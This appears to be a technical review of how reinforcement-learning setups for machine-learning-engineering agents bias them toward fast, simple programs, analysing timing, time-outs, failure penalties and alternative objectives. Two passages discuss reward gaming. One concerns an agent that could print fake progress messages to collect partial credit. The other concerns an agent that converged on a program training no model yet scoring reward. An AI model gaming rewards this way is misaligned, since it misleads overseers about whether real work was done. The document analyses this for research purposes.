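The training rule also affects whether fast solutions have to wait for slow ones. Group-based methods such as GRPO need a whole group of solutions before they can compute an advantage. If 40% of programs are fast and each group has eight, fewer than one group in a thousand contains only fast programs. Nearly every group therefore has to wait for a slow program, which leaves little opportunity to favor fast ones. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) generates one solution per prompt and compares rewards across prompts, so each result is available as soon as it finishes. This makes better use of the machines but removes a safeguard against fast solutions taking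 up too much of the batch.

Published figures mostly describe how much runs vary in length. *Part II* reports that the longest responses can be more than 20 times the median length. *DORA* (2026), which describes another asynchronous training system, reports that the 99th percentile is more than ten times the median, both on a public benchmark and in production. In one case in *Seer* (2025), waiting for the last long responses takes up nearly half of the total generation time. These figures don't measure the bias, which would require showing how far the batches depart from what the model tends to write. *DORA* does warn that existing asynchronous methods risk a sampling bias, and argues that training needs long responses because the model can learn so much from them.

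Asynchronous training doesn't always favor short responses, either. *FlashREINFORCE* replaced individual parts of its method with common alternatives, and the resulting failures included responses that grew until they hit the length limit. Evidence about text length also transfers imperfectly to machine learning engineering, where most of the delay comes from running the program, and a short program can run for a long time. The pizza agent's replies were tightly limited in length, but its programs ran for anywhere from less than a second to at least 115 seconds.

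### Time limits and unknown scores

Slow programs can lose influence even when the learner waits for every program, if each one has a time limit. Yang and colleagues don't state the limit they used.

Unlike a crash, which shows that a program doesn't work, a time-out shows only that the program needs more time than the limit allows. The program's score remains unknown, and statisticians call such an observation censored. The standard example is a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know that these patients survived at least until the study ended, and recording them as having died that day would be a mistake.

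The published reward rule has a similar flaw if it applies to time-outs as written. If the sandbox stops a random forest halfway through training, the program may have earned credit for importing packages, loading data and defining a model, so its reward would be about −9.7, the same as for a program with a bug in its training step. Had the forest finished, it might have scored 0.66. Tian and Yang treat failures even more uniformly, giving every failed script a penalty of −10 and recording its duration as the full time limit. They have a good reason, since the agent could otherwise save time by crashing on the first line. But a promising slow program then gets the same penalty and recorded duration as a script with a typing error.

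Liu and colleagues instead gave a neutral reward to edits that ran out of resources. One could also leave the censored runs out of the batch. This avoids wrongly penalizing the slow program, but training still reinforces the programs that finish within the limit, so they become more common and the slow program becomes rarer.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what to do about time limits in a more general setting, using simulated robots and small puzzles. They distinguish two situations. In one, the limit is part of the task, and the agent should be told how much time remains. In the other, the limit is only a convenience for training, and the algorithm should estimate what would have happened afterwards. It does this by learning toward the target

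$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the latest reward, $\hat{v}(s')$ is the estimated value of carrying on from the state $s'$ that the agent has reached, and $\gamma$ is a discount on future rewards.

One of their tests closely resembles the choice between fast and ambitious programs. An agent on a grid could get a reward of 50 in one corner or 20 in the opposite one. It lost 1 for every move, and each training episode stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. With the corrected target, the agent learned to head for the more valuable goal. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million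 steps.

Whether an MLE agent should learn to avoid time-outs depends on how people will use it. If users will impose the same limit as in training, avoiding time-outs is good engineering, and the agent should be told the limit. The pizza prompt didn't mention one. If training uses a short limit to save compute and users will allow many hours, punishing time-outs teaches the agent to avoid slow solutions that users would accept. The 90-second limit that Zhou and colleagues set for their small artificial tasks would have cut off the forest that took 115 seconds on the pizza task.

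The remedy that Pardo and colleagues propose is hard to apply to this second case because, as they point out, it needs reliable value estimates. Their robots pass through many similar states, so the algorithm can estimate the value of one state from what followed others like it. An MLE agent in the pizza experiment takes one action, writing a whole program, and gets one score at the end. The algorithm would have to predict a missing score from the program's text or from the half-trained model. If every program of that kind has hit the limit, there are no completed examples to learn from.

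Time-outs alone also can't fully explain the pizza agent's behavior. A limit of several minutes gives the agent a reason to finish within it, but no reason to prefer a program that takes half a second over one that takes ten. Selecting the first finishers does favor the faster program, because a ten-second program can lose its place in the batch to quicker ones however generous the limit is.

### Whether the pizza run was asynchronous at all

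It is unclear which mechanism operated in the run that produced the execution-time curve. Yang and colleagues cite RLlib and Acme, two older training frameworks, when they introduce the idea of many actors feeding one learner. But they built their own system on verl, a newer framework for language models, and ran the agent's programs as part of its reward function. *APRIL* (2025), a paper on speeding up the generation of long responses, lists verl among the synchronous frameworks.

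If the run used verl in this way and waited for every program, slow programs did not lose their places or arrive late. Of the mechanisms in this section, only time-outs could then have contributed to the curve. The rest of the fall would need an explanation unrelated to timing, such as fast programs failing less often.

A system labeled "synchronous" may not wait for every program to finish, since *Seer* notes that some nominally synchronous systems put off part of the work to later rounds. Yang and colleagues may also have changed how verl collects results before they produced the curve. Their published algorithm does not wait for every program. It doesn't specify what happens to programs still running when the batch is full, but read literally it discards them, because each round starts with newly written programs and there is no queue for old ones. Their released code, rl4mle, is the place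 to check this, although the code alone may not reveal which settings produced the curve.

An experiment could separate these explanations more directly. Researchers would train the pizza agent twice without the duration-aware gradient, once waiting for all 128 programs to finish and once keeping the first 128 of 256, with a time limit loose enough that hardly any program reaches it. They would record the running time of every program the agent writes, including those that never reach the learner. If execution time falls equally far in both runs, selecting early finishers isn't the cause. Waiting is practical on this task because, with enough machines to run the whole batch in parallel, a program like the 115-second forest would delay each update by about two minutes.

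## Weighting each update by running time

The duration-aware gradient that Yang and colleagues propose is the ordinary policy gradient with one extra factor, the program's execution time $\Delta t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\Delta t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;\hat{A}(s,a)\,\right]$$

A program that ran for 100 seconds has 100 times the influence of a one-second program with the same advantage. The rewards stay the same. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each $\Delta t$ by the average execution time in the batch to avoid overly large updates. In a batch with 127 one-second programs and one 100-second program, the average is 1.77 seconds, so each fast program gets a weight of 0.56 and the slow one gets 56.

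### The proof

Yang and colleagues gave only the informal argument about sample counts in the 2025 version of the paper, but the version published at ICLR 2026 proves that this rule points the update in the right direction. The proof uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one population from a sample of another. Each observation is weighted by its true frequency divided by its frequency in the sample, so over-represented kinds of observation count for less.

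Let $p(s,a)$ be how often prompt $s$ and program $a$ occur together when the current agent writes the programs, and let $g$ stand for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}(s,a)$. The policy gradient is the average of $g$ over $p$. The learner, however, receives programs with a different frequency, $p_{\text{obs}}$, and the proof assumes that this frequency is the true one divided by execution time:

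$$p_{\text{obs}}(s,a) = C\,\frac{p(s,a)}{\Delta t(s,a)}, \qquad C = \left(\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{1}{\Delta t}\right]\right)^{-1}$$

The constant $C$ makes the observed frequencies add up to 1. Dividing the true frequency by the observed one gives the importance weight:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p_{\text{obs}}(s,a)} = \frac{\Delta t(s,a)}{C}$$

An average of the weighted terms over the observed programs then equals the true policy gradient:

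$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{obs}}}[w\,g] = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{obs}}}[\Delta t \cdot g]$$

The last average is the duration-aware gradient. It is the true gradient multiplied by $C$, which is positive, so a small enough step along it raises the expected reward.

(The paper has $1/C$ where the first formula above has $C$, and so arrives at a weight of $C \cdot \Delta t$. With $C$ defined as it is there, the observed frequencies would not add up to 1. The slip affects only the constant and leaves the conclusion intact.)

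Suppose again that the agent is equally likely to write a 1-second or a 100-second program. $C$ is then 1.98 seconds, and the assumption implies that 99% of the observed programs are fast. The weights are about 0.5 for a fast program and 50.5 for a slow one, so the two kinds again have equal influence.

The paper also states that $C$ does not depend on the agent's parameters, which is incorrect because $p$ includes the agent's probability of writing each program. If the agent wrote the slow program 99% of the time, $C$ would be about 50 seconds instead of 2. The error doesn't break the proof, since $C$ is a single positive number at each update, but the learning steps would get smaller as the agent moved from slow to fast programs.

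Dividing by the batch average removes this effect. When the assumption holds, the average execution time of the observed programs is $C$, so the division supplies the missing constant. Tian and Yang drop a similar time factor from their gradient, arguing that common optimisers and limits on gradient size reduce its impact.

### What the proof needs

The weighting depends mainly on the assumed sample, which the usual way of running programs doesn't produce, as the busy-worker calculation showed. It also requires every program the agent might write to have some chance of reaching the learner with a score. A program that always exceeds the time limit has no chance, so no weight can correct for its absence.

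Even with the assumed sample, the estimate is noisy. In the example, a batch of 128 contains 1.3 slow programs on average, and 28% of batches contain none, so weighting has no effect on them. When a batch contains exactly one slow program, that program carries 44% of the total weight, and the batch's effective sample size is only about five equally weighted programs.

The proof also concerns the plain policy gradient, whereas the experiments used PPO, which limits how far one batch can change the agent. With the published settings, PPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by about 20% in the intended direction. The same settings list 100 passes over each batch, which may be enough for even a lightly weighted fast program to reach the limit. The weight may therefore affect how soon a program's tokens reach the limit more than how far their probabilities move. It is unclear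 how much of the intended correction remains.

### When programs arrive in other proportions

This part applies the duration weight to the other ways of collecting programs described earlier. The calculations are new and do not come from the paper.

When the learner keeps only the first programs to finish, the right weight for each program is the inverse of its chance of entering the batch. In the earlier example with 40% fast programs, every fast program entered the batch, but only 26 of the 154 slow ones did, a chance of 17%. The right weights are therefore 1 for a fast program and about 6 for a slow one. If a fast program takes 1 second and a slow one takes 100, the duration-aware gradient instead uses weights of 1 and 100. This gives slow programs 96% of the influence, although they were 60% of what the agent wrote.

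The error can also go the other way. If the slow programs took 2 seconds, the batch would be the same, but the weight would give them only 34% of the influence. A program's chance of getting into the batch depends on the order in which programs finish, and the ratio of their running times is a poor guide to that chance.

Once half of the programs are fast, the batch contains no slow ones. Every program in it takes about a second, so every weight is close to 1 and the duration-aware gradient is the same as the ordinary one. The weighting therefore has no effect when selection against slow programs is most severe. It might still help indirectly, since giving slow programs more weight earlier in training could keep the agent from reaching that point.

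In other systems, the sample already matches what the agent writes, because the learner waits for every program or has drawn from a queue long enough for slow results to arrive at their normal rate. Weighting by running time then introduces a bias toward slow programs. Suppose the earlier batch still has 50 crashes, 40 fast programs and 10 slow ones, but the slow ones score only 0.55, against 0.64 for the fast ones. Every working program still has an advantage above 5. If each slow program has a weight of 100, the slow programs together contribute about 25 times as much to the update as the fast ones, despite their lower scores.

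When failures are rare, the weight increases both the boosts and the penalties for slow programs. A slow program that scores slightly above average gets 100 times the boost of an equally good fast one, and a slow program that scores slightly below average gets 100 times the penalty.

Time-outs are the worst case, because a program that hits the limit has run longer than any other. Suppose the limit is 600 seconds, the average reward is 0.64, and a timed-out program gets a reward of −9.7 and a recorded duration of 600 seconds. A forest that takes 115 seconds and scores 0.66 has an advantage of 0.02. One time-out has as much influence as roughly 500 such forests without the weight, and roughly 2,700 with it. One such time-out in a batch of one-second programs would also raise the average duration to 5.7 seconds, which would cut the weight of every other program by more than 80%. The agent would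 learn to avoid slow programs, which the weight is meant to prevent.

PPO's limits would reduce the effect of such an update, and keeping only the first programs to finish would exclude most timed-out programs from the batch. The danger is greatest when training waits for every program, although waiting is otherwise the fairest way to collect them. Excluding time-outs from the weighting would be a simple precaution.

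### What the ablation found

In an ablation, Yang and colleagues plotted average execution time during training with and without the weight. The plot shows two scores, 0.62 and 0.67, and the label "more expensive". According to the caption, the agent trained with the weight found gradient boosting (boosted decision trees), which scored higher than logistic regression. So 0.67 is presumably that agent's score, and 0.62 the score of the agent trained without the weight, which settled on logistic regression.

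This gap of 0.05 is larger than the 0.01 gap between the random forest and logistic regression on the first execution-time curve. Neither the caption nor the text names the competition, but the scores are consistent with the pizza task. If so, logistic regression scored 0.64 in one uncorrected run and 0.62 in another, and the gain over the better run is only 0.03. The two final programs may also have used different inputs, in which case the type of model accounts for only part of the difference.

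Across tasks, the best programs from duration-aware training were on average 3.85% better than those from plain PPO. Neither this figure nor the proof appears in the 2025 version. Yang and colleagues don't break the figure down by task or give a margin of error. It is the smallest of the three gains they report for parts of their method. The others are 8% for prompts to improve an earlier solution and 22.06% for partial credit.

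An average of this kind can come almost entirely from one competition. In the paper's full results for the improvement prompts, the log loss on the leaf species task fell from 0.469 to 0.124. This 74% improvement accounts for about 6 of the 8 percentage points in the average for those prompts, and luck may have played a large part, because the 0.469 has a standard error of 0.244. If the 3.85% covers all twelve tasks, a 46% improvement on one of them would produce it, even with no change on the other eleven.

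Even a solid gain would not show why the weight helped. If the learner was already receiving slow programs in the right proportion, the weight gave extra reinforcement to slow programs that work, rather than correcting a biased sample. That could keep the agent trying gradient boosting long enough to get it right. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train with and without the weight while waiting for every program to finish. Any benefit from the weight there could not come from correcting the sample. They could also shuffle the weights among the programs in each batch to check that any gain depends on execution time and not just on uneven weights.

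Execution time fell in both runs. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that with duration-aware updates "an agent stops favoring faster solutions", but in the ablation section they write that the agent "still tends to find faster executing solutions". Both statements can be true if "favoring" means preferring speed more than the scores justify. They seem to mean this, since they explain that high-scoring programs tend to be fast. But the plot can't establish that this preference is gone, because a leftover bias toward speed would produce the same downward curve. The comparison shows only that the weighted run found a slower and better program than the unweighted run, even though its programs still became faster on average.

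The evidence for the method comes from the team that invented it. The student project that repeated the pizza experiment doesn't report testing the weighting. In 2026, Yang worked on execution time again, this time with Tian. They used a different method, which penalizes a program for its running time, and compared it with "vanilla RL".

### Other ways to correct for timing

Several other corrections act on which programs reach the learner, or on the weight each one gets once it is there.

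| Correction | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every program | Lost places and late arrival | Time-outs | Idle machines |
| Carry unfinished runs over | Lost places | Bias at the start, outdated results | More complex training |
| Weight by the chance of entering the batch | Unequal chances | Programs with no chance | Noisy updates |
| Allow more time per program | Missing scores | Lost places and late arrival | Compute spent on long runs |

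The slowdown from waiting for every program to finish can be moderate in practice, although Yang and colleagues rejected waiting as wasteful. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that, over 40 matched training steps for an MLE agent, a step took 97.0 minutes on average with waiting and 50.8 minutes without, so waiting roughly doubled the time. The ratio would be higher where a few programs run far longer than the rest. Asynchronous training avoids the wait, but it needs separate pools of GPUs for generation and learning because they run at the same time, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system.

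The faster scheme in *Frontis-MA1* carries unfinished work over and uses a queue of completed groups of solutions. This can favor tasks whose programs finish or crash quickly, but the measured imbalance was tiny. In two representative runs, the number of steps spent on each task stayed within two steps of the median. This is good evidence that a queue can give slow tasks about as many steps as fast ones. The evidence is weaker for slow and fast programs within the same task, although using complete groups should protect the slow ones there too.

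A queue still favors fast work at the start, because slow results have not yet arrived. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a remedy for a language model whose responses vary in length. Before the first update, the system generates several batches' worth of responses, which gives the long ones time to finish. It then sorts the stored responses by length, divides them into bins, and fills each batch with the oldest response from each bin. This is meant to keep the model from learning a false link between length and reward. An MLE system could sort programs by execution time in the same way.

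Outdated results are harder to deal with. According to *Part II*, applying PPO unchanged to samples from older versions of a model can bias the gradient and destabilise training. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* therefore ignores the outdated part of a response, and drops the whole response if too little of it is recent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also describes ignoring tokens that are too old.

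These rules suit a model that keeps writing while its parameters change, because the end of a long response is then more recent than the beginning. They work poorly for an MLE agent because it writes the whole program within seconds and the program then runs for minutes or hours. The program's tokens all become outdated together, so an age limit removes the whole program.

Weighting each update by the inverse of the program's chance of entering the batch is the statistically correct form of duration weighting, and it needs no extra running time. But for many programs that chance is close to zero. It was 17% in the two-speed example only because the slow programs were tied for the remaining places. When running times vary continuously, the cut-off is much sharper. If 256 programs start together and compete for 128 places, a program slower than 45% of what the agent writes gets in about 95%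 of the time. One slower than 55% gets in about 5% of the time, and one slower than 60% gets in less than once in a thousand. When that last program did get in, its update would need a weight of more than 1,000.

Researchers could avoid such weights by choosing 26 of the 256 programs at random in advance and always letting those finish. Every program would then have at least a 10% chance of reaching the learner, so no weight would need to exceed 10. However, training would have to wait for the slow programs among the 26 or carry them over.

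A longer time limit solves a different problem, which is that programs stopped by the sandbox receive no score. Some systems instead fill in a result for unfinished work. *ReCrit* (2026) describes training a model to criticise and revise its answers to scientific questions. Once enough of the batch has finished, the system treats each unfinished revision as if the model had kept its first answer. An MLE agent's unfinished revision could likewise receive the score of the program it started from. A slow revision would then not count as a failure, but any real improvement it made would earn no extra reward.

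Time limits that adapt to the agent's current programs save time but can make the bias worse. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues adjusted the limit during training to keep machines from sitting idle. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises this approach because only short runs gave complete information, which "artificially favors shorter trajectories". In an MLE agent, the bias could reinforce itself. Suppose the limit is always twice the average running time. If half the programs take 1 second and half take 100 seconds, the limit is 101 seconds, which is just enough for the slow ones. If the share of fast programs rises to 51%, the limit falls to about 99 seconds and every slow program times out.

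## Why simple programs that rarely fail win

With a perfect timing correction, training would use programs in the same proportions as the agent writes them, but it would still maximise the average reward. Under Yang and colleagues' reward scheme, this average depends much more on how often programs fail than on how well the working ones predict. Programs that rarely fail tend to be short and simple, and these often run quickly, so a preference for reliability can look like a preference for speed.

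### What one failure costs

A failed program gets about −10 and a valid one gets its score. The calculation that follows is new and does not come from the paper. If a kind of program fails with probability $q$ and scores $v$ when it works, its average reward is

$$\bar{R} = (1-q)\,v - 10\,q = v - q\,(v + 10)$$

One extra percentage point of failure therefore lowers the expected reward by $(v+10)/100$, or about 0.106 for a logistic regression that scores 0.64. The random forest on the first execution-time curve scored only 0.01 more than logistic regression, and gradient boosting in the later ablation scored 0.05 more.

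If a simple program scores $u$ and never fails, a stronger one has the same average reward when its failure rate is

$$q^{*} = \frac{v-u}{v+10}$$

| Simple program | Stronger program | Failure rate at which they tie | The same, if failure earned 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.09% | 1.5% |
| 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.47% | 7.5% |

If the agent wrote only random forests, one failure in every eight batches of 128 would cancel their lead. The last column shows that the preference for reliability exists even without the large penalty, which strengthens it. Time-outs may also count toward the failure rate.

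The published results don't show how strongly this incentive affected the agent, and Yang and colleagues don't report failure rates for each kind of program. A random forest and a logistic regression differ by about one line of code, so an agent that can write one can probably write the other. The difference in reliability is likely to be larger for a more elaborate program, such as the 115-second forest.

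Failure rates also fall with practice. Once the agent can write the harder program as reliably as the simple one, training again favors whichever scores higher. But to reach that point, the agent has to keep writing the harder program while it still earns less on average, and every update in that period makes the agent less likely to write it. If the agent never reached that point, one would expect the plateau seen in the student project, where every program was valid and logistic regression dominated.

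Yang and colleagues normalised the rewards to between 0 and 1 and saw no significant difference. If they shrank the penalty along with the scores, this is unsurprising, because the tie point depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss.

### Partial credit for failed programs

The penalty causes a different problem at the start of training, when most programs fail. If every program in a batch fails and gets −10, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing. Partial credit lets the agent tell failures apart.

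Before a program runs, a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B adds up to seven print statements to it. These show when the program has imported its packages, loaded the data, defined a model, trained it and predicted the test labels, and they mark where it prints its training and testing loss. A pattern search checks the output for these phrases, and each one found adds 0.1 to the reward. A program that crashes while loading the data gets −9.9. One that does everything except write a valid file might get −9.5, and the update moves the agent toward programs like it.

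Partial credit accounts for the 22.06% average gain over plain PPO that Yang and colleagues reported. That average of percentages needs the same caution as their others, but the learning curves for three tasks also rise faster with partial credit.

The agent could try to collect the credit without doing the work. Yang and colleagues explained in the 2025 version that if the agent inserted the statements itself, it would have a reason to print "trained model" without training anything. The copy that inserts them is therefore frozen, so training never changes it. This doesn't close the loophole, since the pattern search would presumably also match a phrase that the agent's own code prints. The size of the rewards is a second defence. All seven statements together are worth 0.7, so a program that fakes them and then fails gets −9.3, while a valid pizza submission that does no better than guessing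 gets 0.5.

The wide gap between failure and success thus discourages both cheating and ambitious programs. On the pizza task, a penalty of −1 would be enough to discourage cheating, since faking every statement would earn −0.3, still well below 0.5. With that penalty, the program that scores 0.67 could fail 3% of the time before losing its lead over the one that scores 0.62.

The same penalty would backfire on tasks where lower scores are better. The trained agent's log loss of 1.081 on the chatbot task becomes a reward of −1.081, so a crash would earn more than its best program. Even −10 isn't always low enough, because the untrained Qwen2.5-3B with AIDE averaged a log loss of 11.48 on that task, for a reward of −11.48. A penalty set just below the range of plausible rewards for each task would avoid both problems.

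Partial credit hardly changes the choice between reliable and ambitious programs. Even with full credit for every failure, the tie point in the second row of the table moves only from 0.47% to 0.50%.

### A program that trained no model

In one competition, the agent avoided the risks of machine learning by writing a program that didn't use it. The program receives a tweet and its sentiment and must pick out the phrase that carries the sentiment. The grader uses Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

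The agent converged on a program that defines this similarity function and applies it to each test tweet. The program compares every word in the tweet with the whole tweet and keeps the word with the highest similarity. It never opens the training data. As printed in the paper, the program always picks the first word, because each word shares only itself with the tweet. All the similarities are therefore equal, and Python's maximum function returns the first of equal values.

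Such a program still earns a real score, because the first word is sometimes part of the right phrase. The 2025 version of the paper links the shortcut to the difficulty of loading training data correctly. A program that skips both loading the data and training on it has fewer places to crash. Any score at or above zero is at least 10 points better than a failure, while a good model adds less than 1 point more.

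Yang and colleagues cite the shortcut as a reason to give partial credit. Partial credit can help indirectly, by guiding the agent through data loading and training until a real model works, but it doesn't make the shortcut less rewarding. A valid submission gets the grader's score whether or not the program trained a model.

### Simple ideas when every run takes equally long

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave every experiment the same running time in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, and their agent still settled on simple ideas. Differences in speed can't explain this result, so it is the best evidence that reliability matters separately.

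The agent in this study writes a research idea in ordinary language. Another language model turns the idea into changes to an existing program, and a cluster of GPUs runs the changed program and returns its result. Training updates only the model that writes the ideas. There were two tasks:

- **Pre-training.** The idea should improve the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. Each run lasts 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and the reward is 1 divided by the final validation loss. The original version of this task measures the time needed to reach a given loss, and the researchers changed it so that running times would not vary widely.
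- **Post-training.** The idea should improve a reinforcement learning method that teaches mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training time is again fixed, and the reward is the highest accuracy on validation problems.

Ideas that failed to run received a reward of 0. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO, using groups of 128 ideas for pre-training and 256 for post-training. GRPO waits for the whole group to finish before it updates the model, so ideas gained nothing by finishing early.

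The average reward rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of pre-training. The best reward in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend. By the end of the pre-training experiment, 119 of 128 ideas used one of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. One change replaces the method that rescales signals inside the network with a similar one, and the other keeps a running average of the model's weights.

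Much of the rise in average reward may come from fewer failures. The unmodified pre-training program has a loss of 3.255 and would earn 0.307, which is more than the trained agent's average. If every idea that ran had merely matched the unmodified program, an increase in the success rate from 63% to 80% would produce the whole improvement. (This is a new calculation, and the true rates may differ because some ideas ran but made the result worse.)

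The agent's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter. Among ideas from the first 20 rounds, the 30% with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. Si and colleagues hypothesise that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which fail more often, so training favours short reasoning.

### The objective or the builder

Si and colleagues discuss two possible causes, which call for different remedies. One is the training objective. Maximizing average reward favors many safe ideas over a single breakthrough, although the breakthrough is worth more to research.

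Their own search experiments illustrate the difference. In these, they prompted large models to propose ideas over ten rounds without any training, and sorted the results into changes of settings and new algorithms. The validation losses for pre-training were as follows (lower is better):

| Model | Settings, average | Algorithms, average | Settings, best | Algorithms, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
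| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

New algorithms were worse on average for all three models, but they produced the best result for two of them and tied for the third. An agent trained on average reward would learn to change settings instead. That would sometimes have been the right approach on the post-training task, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet's winning idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4% by removing parts of the standard algorithm and tuning the settings carefully.

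The other possible cause is the model that turns ideas into code. Si and colleagues report that most coding errors occurred when an idea involved complicated changes or software packages that the environment lacked. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's post-training ideas ran 84% of the time when it implemented them itself, but only 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. So a failed run is often poor evidence about the idea, and the agent learns to avoid whatever the coding model can't handle. In the pizza experiment, the same small model chose the method and wrote the code, and there too a good plan could receive the penalty for a bug.

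The two causes reinforce each other, since a weak builder makes complex ideas fail and those failures lower their average reward. The tolerable failure rate differs between the tasks. The best pre-training idea from the search would have earned 0.318, only 0.011 more than the unmodified program. If it failed more than 3.5% of the time, a harmless change that always ran would have earned more on average. The best post-training idea could have failed 31% of the time before falling behind such a change. (These figures are also new calculations.) The risk of failure is therefore a more convincing explanation for the pre-training task than for the post-training task.

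Si and colleagues tried three remedies, none of which produced a clear gain, and stopped them early. Showing the agent results from the previous round made little difference. A bonus for length kept the reasoning long but didn't raise the total reward, which suggests that short reasoning is a symptom, not the cause. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas kept the ideas varied but didn't make them markedly better. With all three remedies, training still rewarded the average result rather than the best one, and the builder was no better. Leaving failed runs out of each group's average would be a simple way to separate these two causes, because if the agent still settled on the same two ideas, the failures were not the reason.

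### Rewarding the best of several attempts

An objective can instead reward an agent for the best of several attempts. Suppose a safe program always scores 0.64, and an ambitious one scores 0.70 in one attempt out of five and otherwise fails with −10. The table compares three agents, each of which makes eight independent attempts:

| What the agent writes | Average reward | Expected best of eight |
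|---|---|---|
| Always the safe program | 0.64 | 0.640 |
| Each program half of the time | −3.61 | 0.667 |
| Always the ambitious program | −7.86 | −1.10 |

The mixed agent has a very low average reward but gives the best result after eight attempts. A failed attempt does no harm as long as another one works, and all eight fail less than 0.1% of the time. Relying on the ambitious program alone is still a bad idea, because all eight attempts would then fail about 17% of the time.

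The right objective depends on how people will use the agent. Someone who runs it once and needs a working model should want reliability, but if they can run it many times and test the results, they should care about the best one. Yang and colleagues trained their agent on average reward but reported the best of 128 programs, so they didn't train it for the measure they used to judge it.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, tested an objective of this kind. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution it finds. They argue that average reward can make a model collapse onto safe actions when riskier ones might lead to a discovery. They use an entropic objective, which *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes, for one starting point, as

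$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward of one attempt, and $\beta$ sets how much the highest rewards count. When $\beta$ is close to zero, $J_\beta$ is close to the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows, $J_\beta$ approaches the maximum reward. In the example above, the ambitious program scores higher than the safe one once $\beta$ exceeds about 27.

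The advantage of a solution becomes its share of the exponential reward minus one:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]} - 1$$

The objective amplifies small differences between good programs. With a $\beta$ of 100, a program that scores 0.65 has 2.7 times the exponential weight of one that scores 0.64, and a program that scores 0.70 has about 400 times the weight of the one that scores 0.64. A crash has almost no weight and gets an advantage of about −1, whether the penalty is −10 or −1,000.

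A large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small one leaves too little signal later, so TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ for each starting point. It also starts each attempt from a stored earlier solution, which it selects partly by the best result that solution has led to so far.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested these parts separately on a competition to write a fast program for a GPU calculation. The competition scores the finished program by its running time, so speed is the goal rather than a side effect. Every version they tested generated the same number of solutions. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

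| Training objective | Reuses earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | Yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, fixed $\beta$ | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

The entropic objective cut the running time by 39% compared with average reward when combined with reuse, but the difference was only 1% without it. This is probably because an agent starting from nothing rarely produces an outstanding solution for the objective to reinforce. Reuse breaks an ambitious program into smaller steps, each with a fair chance of working. These results come from single runs on one task, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

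*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that plain GRPO, applied to individual coding tasks in a similar way, peaked after one or two steps and then got worse. The paper attributes the difference from TTT-Discover to how informative the rewards are. But its experiments also lacked TTT-Discover's entropic objective and reuse of solutions, and generated 320 solutions instead of 25,600, so the cause is still unclear.

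The test closest to machine learning engineering is a biology task in which programs remove noise from measurements of gene activity. TTT-Discover trained on one dataset and scored 0.71 and 0.73 on two others, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method. A search with the same model but no training scored 0.70 and 0.71, so training added little here. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't compare objectives on this task.

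Rewarding the best result also rewards luck. If many pizza programs are about equally good, the highest score partly reflects how well a program happens to suit the 1,000 test requests, and a large $\beta$ strongly reinforces that program. A second set of held-out data is more important for an agent trained this way than for an agent trained on the average result.

### Narrowing without any training

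An agent can settle on a few kinds of idea even without updates to its parameters. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied research loops in which a prompted model proposes a change to a training program, runs it for at most five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improves. The four tasks included pre-training a small language model and teaching one to solve mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed most of the changes.

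Over 500 rounds, the text of the edits continued to vary, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. On the task of training a model to follow instructions, the entropy of the accepted changes across types, a measure of variety, fell from 1.76 to 1.18, equivalent to going from about six equally common types to about three. GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern on this task. Raising the model's temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, which makes its output more random, had almost no effect.

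He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the model's initial habits. The model strongly favours changes to the learning rate and the optimiser, and keeping whatever improves the score amplifies this tendency. These loops already work much like a best-of-several objective, because a failed change uses up one round and the program then returns to its earlier state. So a better objective may not be enough to keep an agent's ideas varied.

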